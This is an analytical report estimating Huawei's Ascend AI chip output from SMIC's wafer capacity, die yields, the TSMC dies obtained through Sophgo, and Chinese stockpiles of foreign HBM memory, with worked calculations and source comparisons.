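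Scanners also run below their rated speed on advanced work. To align the repeated exposures of multipatterning, a factory may measure more points on the wafer before exposing it or move the wafer more slowly. If the alignment is still poor, engineers can strip off the light-sensitive coating and repeat the exposure, which uses another pass without producing another wafer. The table's slow case allows for a 40 percent loss, but SMIC's actual loss is unknown.

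The other tools in the factory are probably more important than any of these. The usual form of multipatterning at 7 nm uses spacers. The factory prints a set of lines, deposits a thin film over them, etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines, and then removes the lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, the spacers, so the pattern has twice as many features as the scanner printed. Further exposures then cut away the parts that the design does not need. Deposition and etching tools do most of this work, and inspection tools have to check the result at several points. A factory with no spare etching capacity therefore can't process more wafers, even if it has idle scanners.

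American companies are strong in these tools. Applied Materials and Lam Research make deposition and etching equipment, KLA makes inspection equipment, and US controls restrict all three much more tightly than they restrict ASML. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the three sold $786 million of equipment in 2024 to Chinese companies that were on a restricted list at the time, about a quarter of what ASML sold to such companies. But many etching and deposition tools work equally well on old and new processes, and an unlisted Chinese company can buy them without a licence. Between 2021 and 2024 the Commerce Department also approved 110 of one toolmaker's 196 requests to supply SMIC or its affiliates. The committee thinks those approvals were very unlikely to cover tools for advanced chips, but it warns that factories can divert general-purpose equipment to advanced lines.

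TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) supports the view that lithography is not the main difficulty. It says SMIC has little room to raise its 7 nm-class output because critical equipment and spare parts are restricted and the switch to Chinese-made tools has made its production lines less stable. Each lithography scanner also needs a coater track, which applies and develops the light-sensitive coating. According to Tom's Hardware, Tokyo Electron of Japan had 89 percent of the world market for tracks in 2022, and Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the coating used in immersion lithography.

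An analyst could in theory run the formula for each kind of tool and take the smallest result, as with the inputs to a package. But the data for etching and inspection tools are worse than for lithography, because these tools come from more suppliers and in many more models, and a factory can use the same tool for different steps.

### Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity

Because counting scanners gives such imprecise results, analysts estimate SMIC's capacity by tracking its factories, equipment orders and suppliers. The most detailed published series, from Patel and colleagues in September 2025, covers SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below for all customers. The last two columns apply the worked example and the most pessimistic case from the earlier table.

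| Date | Wafers a month (modelled) | Scanners at 3,500 wafers each | Scanners at 1,080 wafers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45,000 | 13 | 42 |
| 2026 | 60,000 | 18 | 56 |
| 2027 | 80,000 | 23 | 75 |

The growth from 2025 to 2027 would take only 10 more scanners in the first case and 33 in the second. China probably received about 90 in 2024. Scanner supply would therefore allow a faster expansion than SemiAnalysis forecasts, so only evidence about other factors can support the forecast.

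Later assessments of this capacity give no wafer count. In December 2025, TrendForce expected competition for N+2 wafers to prevent Cambricon from tripling its output. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, still called that capacity limited in July. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers what would happen if foundries like SMIC doubled their wafer capacity. Doubling SemiAnalysis's figure of 45,000 would give 90,000 wafers a month, more than SemiAnalysis expects even in 2027, but TechInsights presents the doubling as something China might do and gives no date.

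These accounts can be reconciled with SemiAnalysis's view that memory, not SMIC's wafers, limits Ascend output. Liang and Li compare the wafer supply with what fifteen chip designers want, and several of those designers cannot count on the priority Huawei gets. Huawei can therefore have plenty of wafers while Biren or Moore Threads runs short. If designers move to memory that is easier to get, Huawei could run short of wafers too.

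Estimates also define "advanced" differently. SemiAnalysis means 7 nm and below. The House Select Committee on the CCP uses the threshold in the US export rules, which includes 14 and 16 nm, and says that Chinese capacity in this wider class has grown only a little since the controls began. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC is expanding its Beijing plants for both 7 nm and 14 nm chips, so a figure for the expansion could include many wafers that won't be used for Ascend chips. SMIC's accounts don't separate these wafers from the rest. Its revenue rose by 36 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but that covers everything from phone processors to simple chips for household appliances.

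It seems reasonable to treat 45,000 as a plausible central estimate for the end of 2025, and the 2026 and 2027 figures as forecasts that no published count has yet confirmed or corrected. The share of these wafers that goes to Ascend and the number of good dies per wafer are separate estimates, each with large errors.

### Factories linked to Huawei

SMIC may not be the only Chinese company making advanced logic. Since about 2022, analysts and US officials have described a group of factories that officially belong to other companies but work for Huawei. ChinaTechNews's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) says the alleged network has at least 11 factories. Huawei denies that the network exists.

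Four companies come up most often: Pengxinwei (PXW), Pengxinxu (PST), SwaySure and SiEn. A holding company of the Shenzhen city government owns PXW, PST and SwaySure, as well as SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that PST, SwaySure and SiEn were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. This finding comes from the toolmakers' own records, so it is good evidence that the factories exist and were equipped on a large scale.

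The evidence that Huawei controls them is less direct. Common ownership could simply mean that Shenzhen invests in local chip companies, as many Chinese cities do. In 2025 the *Financial Times* published satellite images of an advanced production line that it attributed to Huawei and linked to SwaySure. In December 2022 the Commerce Department put PXW on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named, and it added the other three two years later. ChinaTechNews treats the listings as the closest thing to official confirmation. They show what US investigators concluded, perhaps from intelligence, but the public can't check the reasoning. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates the factories, and attribute $7.3 billion of 2024 equipment spending to it, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The evidence makes a close relationship very likely.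 Formal control is harder to establish, but it matters less for an estimate of chip output than what the factories produce.

There is much less information on that point. PXW concentrates on advanced logic, so it could plausibly make Ascend dies, while SwaySure makes memory. Converting the total floor space or equipment budget of all eleven factories into logic wafers will therefore overstate logic output, possibly by a great deal. Patel and colleagues mention reports that the Huawei factories' combined production could exceed SMIC's in 2026, but they say SMIC was still making all of Huawei's high-volume chips in September 2025. A new factory usually takes a year or more to reach steady production after its first equipment arrives, and one that starts with a difficult process may take longer.

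Double counting is easy because "Huawei's wafers" can mean wafers made for Huawei or wafers made by factories linked to it. With invented numbers, suppose SMIC processes 60,000 advanced wafers a month, of which 20,000 are for Huawei, and that Huawei's own factories process another 10,000:

China's total: 60,000 + 10,000 = 70,000

Huawei's supply: 20,000 + 10,000 = 30,000

Adding SMIC's 60,000 wafers to Huawei's 30,000 gives 90,000, which counts 20,000 twice. ASML's sales to China already include scanners that went to PXW or SwaySure, so adding a separate allowance for Huawei's factories to an estimate based on the national fleet would count those machines twice. SMIC and Huawei also work together on manufacturing processes, so a line that SMIC's engineers help run for Huawei could appear in both companies' totals.

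### Servicing and Chinese-made machines

The fleet's condition matters more than its size, because scanners need frequent maintenance and a steady supply of parts. ASML still services most of its machines in China. Tom's Hardware reports that Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said the company can't use export-controlled American spare parts. Chinese factories have upgraded older scanners through unofficial suppliers.

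The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go much further by banning sales of all immersion scanners to China, including the NXT:1980i, and servicing of the machines already there. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. The bill's supporters have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill before the end of 2026 (葉, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 2026), but IO+ reported on 8 December that it might slip to 2027 (*U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). The Dutch government is resisting the proposal (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*, 2026).

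A ban on sales alone would probably have little effect on AI chips for several years, because China already has many more scanners than its advanced lines need. A servicing ban would lower utilisation. If utilisation fell from 70 to 20 percent in the worked example, each machine would process 1,000 wafers a month instead of 3,500, and SMIC would need 45 machines for 45,000 wafers. It could still get them by moving scanners from less important work, and it could strip others for parts. Output of memory and mature chips would fall first. The main unknown is how quickly the machines would deteriorate without ASML's engineers, and no one has tried to run a fleet of this size without them.

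Opponents of the bill argue that it would help China build its own scanners. ASML's finance chief has said so, though the company has up to $9 billion of sales at stake, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The engineer @lithos_graphein argues that once ASML withdrew, a Chinese toolmaker could service the abandoned machines, take them apart and collect the operating data that ASML uses to improve its designs and that even the factories can't see. The House committee had already responded to the general argument, saying that China gives domestic toolmaking such high priority that losing imports would not make it try harder. That response addresses China's motivation but not its access to the data, so it leaves the engineer's argument largely unanswered.

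Chinese-made immersion scanners have only just reached production. In July 2026 a single unnamed source identified their maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023. RANE's *China mass production of immersion DUV lithography machines begins* (2026) reports a plan to ship about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027 to SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. Applying the formula of 3,500 wafers a month per machine to these scanners would be a serious misuse, because it assumes that a first-generation machine matches ASML's in speed and reliability and aligns patterns well enough for 7 nm work. There is no evidence yet for any of this. For all 25 machines, the formula would give 87,500 wafers a month, more than SemiAnalysis expects from SMIC in 2027. The AI Futures Project's median forecast for a commercially viable Chinese scanner capable of 7 nm is 2035, with a range from 2032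 to 2038. Until then, the Chinese machines are more likely to take over simpler layers and older products, which would free imported scanners that SMIC's advanced lines do not yet need.

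## From wafers to working logic dies

To convert a wafer count into a count of working Ascend dies, an analyst needs to know how many dies fit on a wafer, what fraction of them work (the yield), and what share of the wafers Huawei uses for Ascend. The analyst can calculate the first from the dimensions of the die and the wafer. Huawei and SMIC keep the other two secret, and outside estimates of the yield differ by a factor of two. Huawei also had a large stock of dies from TSMC, so for two years it could sell Ascend chips that contained nothing made at SMIC.

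### Dies per wafer and the yield model

A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer = π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer:

665 mm² die (910B and 910C): 106.3 − 25.8 = about 80

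400 mm² die (950): 176.7 − 33.3 = about 143

CSIS also calculates roughly 80 dies per wafer for the Ascend 910B, whose die it puts at 665.61 mm². The true numbers are probably a little lower, because the formula leaves out the narrow strips the saw removes between dies.

The simplest yield model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a die:

die yield = exp(−D × A)

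D is the defect density, the average number of defects per square centimetre. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor of 137 mm² (1.37 cm²). It assumes that 70 percent of these dies work, which implies:

D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 = 0.26 defects per cm²

At that density, the yields of the two Ascend dies are:

665 mm²: exp(−0.26 × 6.65) = 18%, or 14 good dies out of 80

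400 mm²: exp(−0.26 × 4.00) = 35%, or 50 good dies out of 143

These figures show why Huawei shrank the die for the 950. The last row of the table describes a hypothetical chip with the 950's total logic area on a single die.

| Design | Dies per wafer | Die yield | Good dies | Packages they could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C: two dies of 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| 950: two dies of 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 | 25 |
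| Hypothetical: one die of 800 mm² | 65 | 12% | 8 | 8 |

Splitting 800 mm² of logic into two dies triples the number of packages per wafer, because a defect then wastes 400 mm² of silicon instead of 800. This requires testing the dies before assembly. If Huawei paired untested dies, both would work only 12 percent of the time (0.35 × 0.35), no better than the single large die. TechInsights also describes combining smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

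The smaller die also gives more computing speed per wafer, even though each 950 is slower than a 910C when measured in H100 equivalents. Seven 910Cs equal about 5.5 H100s, while twenty-five 950s equal about 12.6.

These estimates depend on the assumed 70 percent yield for SMIC's phone processors. CSIS gives a range of 50 to 70 percent, and at 50 percent the defect density would be 0.51. The large Ascend die would then yield only about 3 percent, or three dies per wafer. CSIS puts that die's yield at 20 percent, which implies a phone yield of 72 percent, so its two figures are consistent only near the top of the phone range.

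Real defects also tend to cluster, which spoils fewer dies than an even scatter would. A common variant of the formula allows for this:

die yield = (1 + D × A ÷ α)^−α

A lower α means more clustering. With α set to 3 and the phone yield still at 70 percent, the yields rise to 24 percent for the 665 mm² die and 39 percent for the 400 mm² die. The smaller die's advantage shrinks slightly but remains clear. Neither version covers faults that affect a whole wafer, such as poorly aligned exposures, which can spoil small dies as easily as large ones.

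The comparison between the 910C and the 950 is also weaker because SMIC makes the 910C's dies on N+2, while Epoch AI expects it to make the 950's on N+3, which is harder to manufacture. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a newer phone processor, the Kirin 9030, and measured N+3's finest wiring at 32.5 nm from one line to the next, 19 percent tighter than N+2's. The cross-sections suggest that SMIC repeats the spacer step, so that each printed line leaves four features instead of two. If this raised the defect density to 0.40, the 950's die would yield 20 percent and a wafer would supply 14 packages, still twice as many as for the 910C.

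### Selling dies with faulty cores

Some dies with defects can still be used. An AI die contains many copies of the same computing core, so if testing finds a faulty core, the manufacturer can permanently disconnect it by blowing tiny electrical fuses and sell the die as a slightly slower product. A defect in the circuits that all the cores share, such as the connections to memory, usually makes the whole die unusable.

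Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 665 mm² die has 25 cores covering 60 percent of its area, and that the defect density is 0.26. Such a die has 1.73 defects on average:

no defect in the shared 40 percent: exp(−1.73 × 0.4) = 50%

all 25 cores work: exp(−1.73 × 0.6) = 35%

no more than one core is faulty: 73%

no more than two are faulty: 92%

Multiplying each core figure by the 50 percent for the shared area gives the yield of saleable dies:

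| Faulty cores the seller accepts | Usable yield | Usable dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 14 |
| One | 36% | 29 |
| Two | 46% | 37 |

Accepting dies with one faulty core doubles the output without any improvement in the factory. Two people could therefore honestly report yields of 18 and 36 percent for the same wafers.

Nvidia designs its chips with spare parts for this reason. Huawei can presumably do the same, but CSIS reported in March 2025 that Huawei's customers had little interest in dies with reduced performance. That may have changed as Ascend chips became scarcer. CSIS also counts a die as fully functional if its defects don't affect performance, so the 20 percent figure from CSIS may already include dies in which a spare core replaces a faulty one.

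### Reported yields

The best-known yield figure comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported in February 2025 that Huawei had raised its yield to nearly 40 percent from 20 percent a year earlier. Tsai and Li's summary of the story, *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, adds that Huawei was aiming for 60 percent. TechNode (2025) and Saleem, in *Mizuho*, report an estimate by the investment bank Mizuho, and Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports one by Morgan Stanley. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* repeats Bloomberg's yield figure for Cambricon.

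| Date | Source | Product and process | Yield | Basis | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | *Financial Times* | Ascend 910C, N+2 | Nearly 40% | Leaked by two people | Unclear |
| March 2025 | CSIS | Ascend 910B die, N+2 | About 20% | Leaked by industry sources | Dies with full performance |
| March 2025 | CSIS | Huawei phone processors | 50–70% | Reported, no source given | Dies |
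| May 2025 | Mizuho | Ascend 910C, 7 nm-class | About 30% | Analyst's estimate | Probably dies |
| 2025 | Morgan Stanley | Ascend 910B, 7 nm-class | 30%, rising to 70% by 2027 | Assumed in a revenue forecast | Probably dies |
| December 2025 | Bloomberg | Cambricon's largest dies, N+2 | About 20% | Reported | Dies |
| December 2025 | TrendForce | N+3 and N+4, no product named | About 20% | Analyst's estimate | Not stated |
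| 2026 | Epoch AI | Kirin 9020 phone processor | 70% | Assumed for illustration | Dies |

None of these is a published measurement, because measuring yield requires the factory's own test results. Outsiders can only measure the area of a die in a chip they have bought.

CSIS disputes the 40 percent figure. Its industry sources said the figure was still 20 percent, and it suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that worked at reduced performance. The example with 25 cores shows that this is plausible. Or CSIS's sources may have been out of date, since yields on a growing production line can change a good deal in a few months.

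Bloomberg's figure for Cambricon is useful because it came nine months later and concerns the same process. If Cambricon's largest die measures about 800 mm², a 20 percent yield implies a defect density of 0.20 per cm², at which a 665 mm² Ascend die would yield about 26 percent. A reasonable estimate of the yield of fully working Ascend dies in 2025 is therefore 20 to 30 percent. The 40 percent figure more likely covers all the dies Huawei could sell, including partly defective ones.

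Some sources also leave unclear whether their figures refer to dies or to finished chips. Wccftech quotes the *Financial Times*'s definition of yield, the share of "functional chips made on its production line", which could mean either. TechNode applies Mizuho's 30 percent to the 910C, a finished package, while Saleem attributes it to SMIC, which makes only the dies. The difference matters because some chips fail during packaging. CSIS heard that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, and combining that with a 40 percent die yield happens to give 30 percent. If Mizuho's figure already included packaging, an analyst who deducted packaging losses again would undercount Huawei's output by a quarter.

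Most forecasters expect yields to rise. According to CSIS, SMIC was short of the inspection and measuring tools engineers use to find the causes of defects, and it obtained more from other Chinese factories in early 2025. Higher volume should also help, because engineers learn from each batch. But Morgan Stanley's forecast of a 70 percent yield by 2027 looks optimistic for a die this large. It would require a defect density of 0.054, about a fifth of the level in Epoch AI's illustration.

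CSIS says that about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. Nvidia's main AI chip that year, the A100, has an area of 826 mm², so TSMC's defect density was about 0.107 defects per cm². Morgan Stanley's forecast would require SMIC to reach half that density without EUV, unless the 70 percent includes many dies with disabled cores.

### Who gets SMIC's wafers

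Huawei's phone processors compete with its AI chips for capacity on SMIC's advanced lines. About 459 Kirin 9020 dies fit on a wafer, and 321 work at 70 percent yield. The same wafer would supply 14 good Ascend dies, enough for seven 910Cs before packaging losses. Huawei therefore gives up about 46 phone processors for each 910C.

Phones use a lot of wafers despite their small dies. Ten million Kirin processors take about 31,000 wafers, or 2,600 a month over a year. Epoch AI says that Huawei's phones sell in the tens of millions, so they could easily need 5,000 to 10,000 wafers a month. CSIS says that Huawei also needs the same 7 nm-class capacity for laptops, data centres and telecoms equipment.

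Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that a fairly low share of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend, because phone processors made more business sense. They thought this could change quickly. In their view, Huawei has room to make fewer phone processors, since other Chinese phone makers can still buy theirs from TSMC. They also believed that Huawei had obtained server processors and networking chips from TSMC through shell companies, which would leave more of SMIC's wafers for AI. If that supply ended, SMIC would have to make those chips as well.

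The government has apparently intervened in Huawei's favour. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that authorities were rationing SMIC's output and directing it to Huawei. CSIS had earlier heard that Huawei had enough influence to limit how much capacity its domestic rivals received. Neither report shows how Huawei divides its share of wafers between phone and Ascend chips.

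Cambricon is the most important of those rivals. It aims to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its advanced Siyuan 590 and 690. If each of those 300,000 chips used one die as large as an Ascend's, and each wafer yielded 16 good dies, Cambricon would need 18,750 wafers, or about 1,600 a month. That is less than 4 percent of the 45,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis estimates for SMIC at the end of 2025.

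TrendForce expects even such a small amount to be hard to get, which is odd, although Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba and Baidu also depend on N+2. The 45,000 may include N+3, which would leave far less capacity for N+2. Huawei may also have already taken most of the N+2 capacity, partly for its phones, or the estimate of 45,000 could be too high. SMIC's price increases in August 2026, which James attributes partly to a captive AI market, suggest that buyers are competing for wafers, but they don't show which of the three explanations is right.

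Capacity outside SMIC may ease some of the pressure. MetaX has turned to older processes that are easier to obtain, and joins several small chips together to make up for the lower speed. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, at the government's direction. If Hua Hong starts making Ascend or Cambricon dies in volume, an estimate based only on SMIC's wafers will exclude them.

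### Two claims about SMIC's output

The number of good dies from a given share of capacity is:

good dies a year = wafers a month × 12 × Ascend's share × dies per wafer × die yield

For 45,000 wafers a month and 80 dies per wafer, the results in millions of dies a year are:

| Ascend's share | Wafers a month | 20% yield | 30% yield | 40% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,250 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
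| 9% | 4,050 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 9,000 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 40% | 18,000 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 45,000 | 8.6 | 13.0 | 17.3 |

Patel and colleagues claim that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. At a 9 percent share, this requires a yield of at least 26 percent, which is plausible. A 20 percent yield would barely be enough once SMIC reached the 60,000 wafers a month forecast for 2026. A million dies would make at most half a million 910Cs, since each uses two.

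They also write that Huawei needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". This can't be right:

20,000 × 80 = 1.6 million dies a month, if every die worked

at 20% yield: 320,000 a month, or 3.8 million a year

at 40% yield: 640,000 a month, or 7.7 million a year

The intended figure was probably millions per year, which fits the arithmetic well. Taken literally, the sentence implies at least 24 million dies a year from those wafers, which is three to six times too many.

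Their forecast for 2025 implies a share well above single digits. They expected SMIC to make enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies. CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm-class output at 20,000 wafers a month around the start of 2025. If output rose steadily to 45,000 over the year, it averaged 32,500, and Ascend would have needed 40 percent of it at a 20 percent yield or 20 percent at a 40 percent yield. Both shares are possible, but they are hard to reconcile with their remark that only a fairly low percentage went to Ascend.

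### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

US rules forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei in September 2020. According to TechSpot, which cites Reuters, Huawei got around the ban by giving its design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which passed it to TSMC as its own. Sophgo denies any connection. It says it gave TSMC evidence to support its denial, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

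The scheme came to light in October 2024, when the Canadian firm TechInsights opened an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. By 23 October TSMC had notified the Taiwanese and US governments (Taipei Times, 2024), and it halted the shipments. The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025 (Verdict). That month it also introduced a rule that effectively lets only approved companies order advanced chips from foundries like TSMC. CSIS expects this to prevent a repeat, but warns that an approved company could still be tempted to act as a front.

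Estimates of how many dies Huawei received have risen. In March 2025, CSIS cited government officials who put the number at more than 2 million. A month later, Lennart Heim of RAND counted nearly 3 million that matched Sophgo's order, according to BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. SemiAnalysis gives more than 2.9 million. The figures don't strictly conflict, since "more than 2 million" is a minimum. Heim and SemiAnalysis may have used the same information.

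The money offers a rough check. Epoch AI and Wccftech both put the value of the Sophgo orders at about $500 million. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, so assume $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer, which is in line with common industry estimates. At TSMC's 2020 defect density of 0.107, a 665 mm² die has a yield of 49 percent. Accepting one faulty core, with the same invented layout as before, raises this to 70 percent:

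$500 million ÷ $10,000 = 50,000 wafers

50,000 × 80 = 4.0 million dies in total

fully working, at 49%: about 2.0 million

with up to one faulty core, at 70%: about 2.8 million

The money, the wafer price and the die counts are therefore consistent. The results are close to both CSIS's and SemiAnalysis's figures, but partly by luck. A wafer price of $8,000 would raise each result by a quarter, and TSMC's yields had probably improved by 2023. If Huawei received 2.9 million dies with no faulty cores, at a 49 percent yield, the orders would have cost about $740 million.

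The reported penalty doesn't rule out the higher figure of $740 million. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, and Reuters's sources said TSMC could face $1 billion or more, which would require sales of at least $500 million. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* says TSMC had already received the fine, but the Reuters story described only a possible penalty, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* noted that officials had not yet taken action.

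### What the 910C teardown found

The 910B teardown left open the possibility that Huawei had switched to SMIC for the 910C. TechInsights finished its first analyses of a 910C by late August 2025 (TechInsights, 2025). Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in multiple samples. According to the report, TechInsights had also found HBM2E, an older type of high-bandwidth memory, from Samsung in one sample and from SK Hynix in another.

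TSMC replied that the dies appeared to be the same as those TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, not newer ones. That supports the view that Huawei was drawing on its stockpile and had not found a new way to order from TSMC.

A few samples leave the overall mix uncertain. If half of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies, three chips chosen at random would all contain TSMC dies one time in eight. The samples may not have been random either, since chips bought together often come from the same batch. The sampled chips must also have left the factory before late August, and Huawei had good reason to use its better-tested TSMC dies first. Chips made in late 2025 or 2026 could have a very different mix.

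### How the stock inflated Huawei's output

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Treating all the others as single-die chips gives the number of dies they contain:

2024: 507,000

2025: 2 × 653,000 + 152,000 = 1,458,000

total: 1,965,000

If 80 percent of packages worked after assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei used about 2.46 million dies to make its Ascend chips in those two years. TSMC had supplied more than 2.9 million, so in principle Huawei could have built them all without any dies from SMIC. If TSMC supplied only 2 million, CSIS's minimum, SMIC would have had to provide about 460,000, less than a fifth of the dies used.

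SMIC probably did contribute, since Patel and colleagues include its dies in their figures, but the number of finished chips doesn't show how many dies it supplied. The increase from 507,000 to 805,000 could have happened even if SMIC's yield had stayed at 20 percent, so it is weak evidence that SMIC was improving. Dividing the 805,000 by SMIC's wafers would not give a meaningful estimate of its yield.

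Forecasts of when the stock would run out vary. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to run out within nine months, by about June 2026. Notebookcheck similarly gives the summer of 2026. Bloomberg, citing SemiAnalysis, says more cautiously that Huawei had enough stock for the 910C through the end of 2025. Epoch AI models Huawei's foreign components as used up during 2026. On the figures above, if SMIC had supplied no dies, about 440,000 would have remained at the start of 2026, enough for three months at the 2025 rate. The dies SMIC did supply would have made the stock last longer.

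Huawei's output in 2026 therefore depends much more on SMIC. Epoch AI's estimate for the year, 430,000 910Cs and 1.07 million 950s, makes it possible to calculate how many wafers that takes. With the same 80 percent packaging yield, the 910Cs need 1,075,000 dies. If 440,000 of these come from the TSMC stock, SMIC has to make the other 635,000, which takes about 3,300 wafers a month at 16 good dies each. The 950s need about 2.7 million of the smaller dies:

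at 35% die yield (50 good dies per wafer): about 4,500 wafers a month

at 20% die yield (29 good dies per wafer): about 7,700 wafers a month

The total is between 7,800 and 11,000 wafers a month. If SMIC takes around eight months to turn a logic wafer into a finished Ascend, as JP Morgan estimates, it would have started these wafers between May 2025 and April 2026. If its capacity grew steadily between the figures from CSIS and SemiAnalysis, it averaged about 40,000 wafers a month over that period. Ascend would then have needed 19 to 27 percent of SMIC's advanced wafers. That is much more than the single-digit share SemiAnalysis mentioned, but Huawei could probably get it, given its priority at SMIC.

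## The stockpile of foreign memory

Huawei also had a stockpile of foreign memory, which limited Ascend output more than its stockpile of TSMC dies did. Any estimate for 2026 has to start with how much was left of the HBM that Chinese companies bought before the US controls took effect.

### How many stacks China bought

Nearly every published figure for the stockpile traces back to Patel and colleagues, who estimate that Samsung sold China 11.4 million memory stacks directly. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in December 2024, after the controls were announced but before the compliance deadline. It had memory to spare because its memory had not been chosen for Western AI chips. Other suppliers and other methods of shipment bring the total to 13 million. That is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if every assembly works, as is usually assumed, or 1.3 million if the packaging yield is 80 percent.

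AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) divides the total differently. It says that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung in the nine months when Washington was signalling that controls were coming, and that Chinese companies bought 7 million more in the final month. That would mean Samsung supplied all 13 million. But the SemiAnalysis figures put Samsung's earlier sales at 4.4 million (11.4 − 7), not 6 million. The difference is 1.6 million, the same number that SemiAnalysis attributes to other suppliers and methods. AI Frontiers therefore probably subtracted 7 from 13 and credited the rest to Samsung, in which case its total is not an independent estimate.

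A partial check comes from Epoch AI's data on chip components, which don't start from Samsung's shipments. Epoch AI estimates the size of the world HBM market in each quarter by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. It then subtracts what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used. In the last quarter of 2024, $2.65 billion of a $7.5 billion market was left over. In the next quarter, with the controls in force, the remainder fell to about $940 million. If the December stacks held 16 GB each and cost $12 to $15 per gigabyte, they were worth:

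7,000,000 × 16 GB = 112 million GB

112 million GB × $12 to $15 = $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion

Seven million stacks would fit comfortably within the $2.65 billion, which makes the figure plausible but doesn't confirm it, because a smaller number would fit too. The four American companies used 64 to 68 percent of the world's HBM throughout 2024, so about $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion of the third quarter's $4.9 billion market already went elsewhere. That remainder grew by only about $1 billion in the fourth quarter, enough to pay for roughly four to six million stacks. The remainder also includes purchases by every other chip designer and any errors in the model. Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones.

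### What Huawei had left for 2026

Epoch AI estimates the remaining stock by subtracting the memory in the Ascend chips that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025. A 910B has four 16 GB stacks, for a total of 64 GB, and a 910C has eight stacks.

| Step | Calculation | Stacks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases by all Chinese companies | | 13.0 million | SemiAnalysis's estimate |
| Huawei's share | 13.0 million × 80% | 10.4 million | Assumed |
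| Memory in finished 910Bs | 300,000 × 4 | 1.2 million | Modelled |
| Memory in finished 910Cs | 610,000 × 8 | 4.88 million | Modelled |
| Total use, with packaging losses | (1.2 + 4.88) million ÷ 80% | 7.6 million | Assumed yield |
| Stock at the start of 2026 | 10.4 million − 7.6 million | 2.8 million | Modelled |

The remaining stacks would then make:

2,800,000 ÷ 8 × 80% = 280,000 more 910Cs

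Epoch AI assigns the stockpiled memory to the 910C because it doesn't suit Huawei's newer chips. Most of the stockpile is HBM2E. The eight stacks in a 910C together deliver about 3.2 terabytes a second, or 0.4 each, while the 950DT needs 4 terabytes a second from only four stacks, or 1 each. Huawei therefore can't use its old Samsung memory to make up for a shortage of HBM for the 950DT.

The 280,000 is the small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in either have a big effect. The whole calculation reduces to one line:

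910Cs left = (Huawei's stacks × packaging yield − stacks in finished chips) ÷ 8

= (10.4 million × 0.80 − 6.08 million) ÷ 8 = 280,000

If Huawei received 90 percent of the stacks instead of 80, its purchases would rise by an eighth, but the number of 910Cs it could still make would rise by almost half. Packaging yield has the same effect as Huawei's share because the formula multiplies the two.

| Huawei's share | Packaging yield | 910Cs left for 2026 |
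|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 280,000 |
| 70% | 80% | 150,000 |
| 90% | 80% | 410,000 |
| 80% | 70% | 150,000 |
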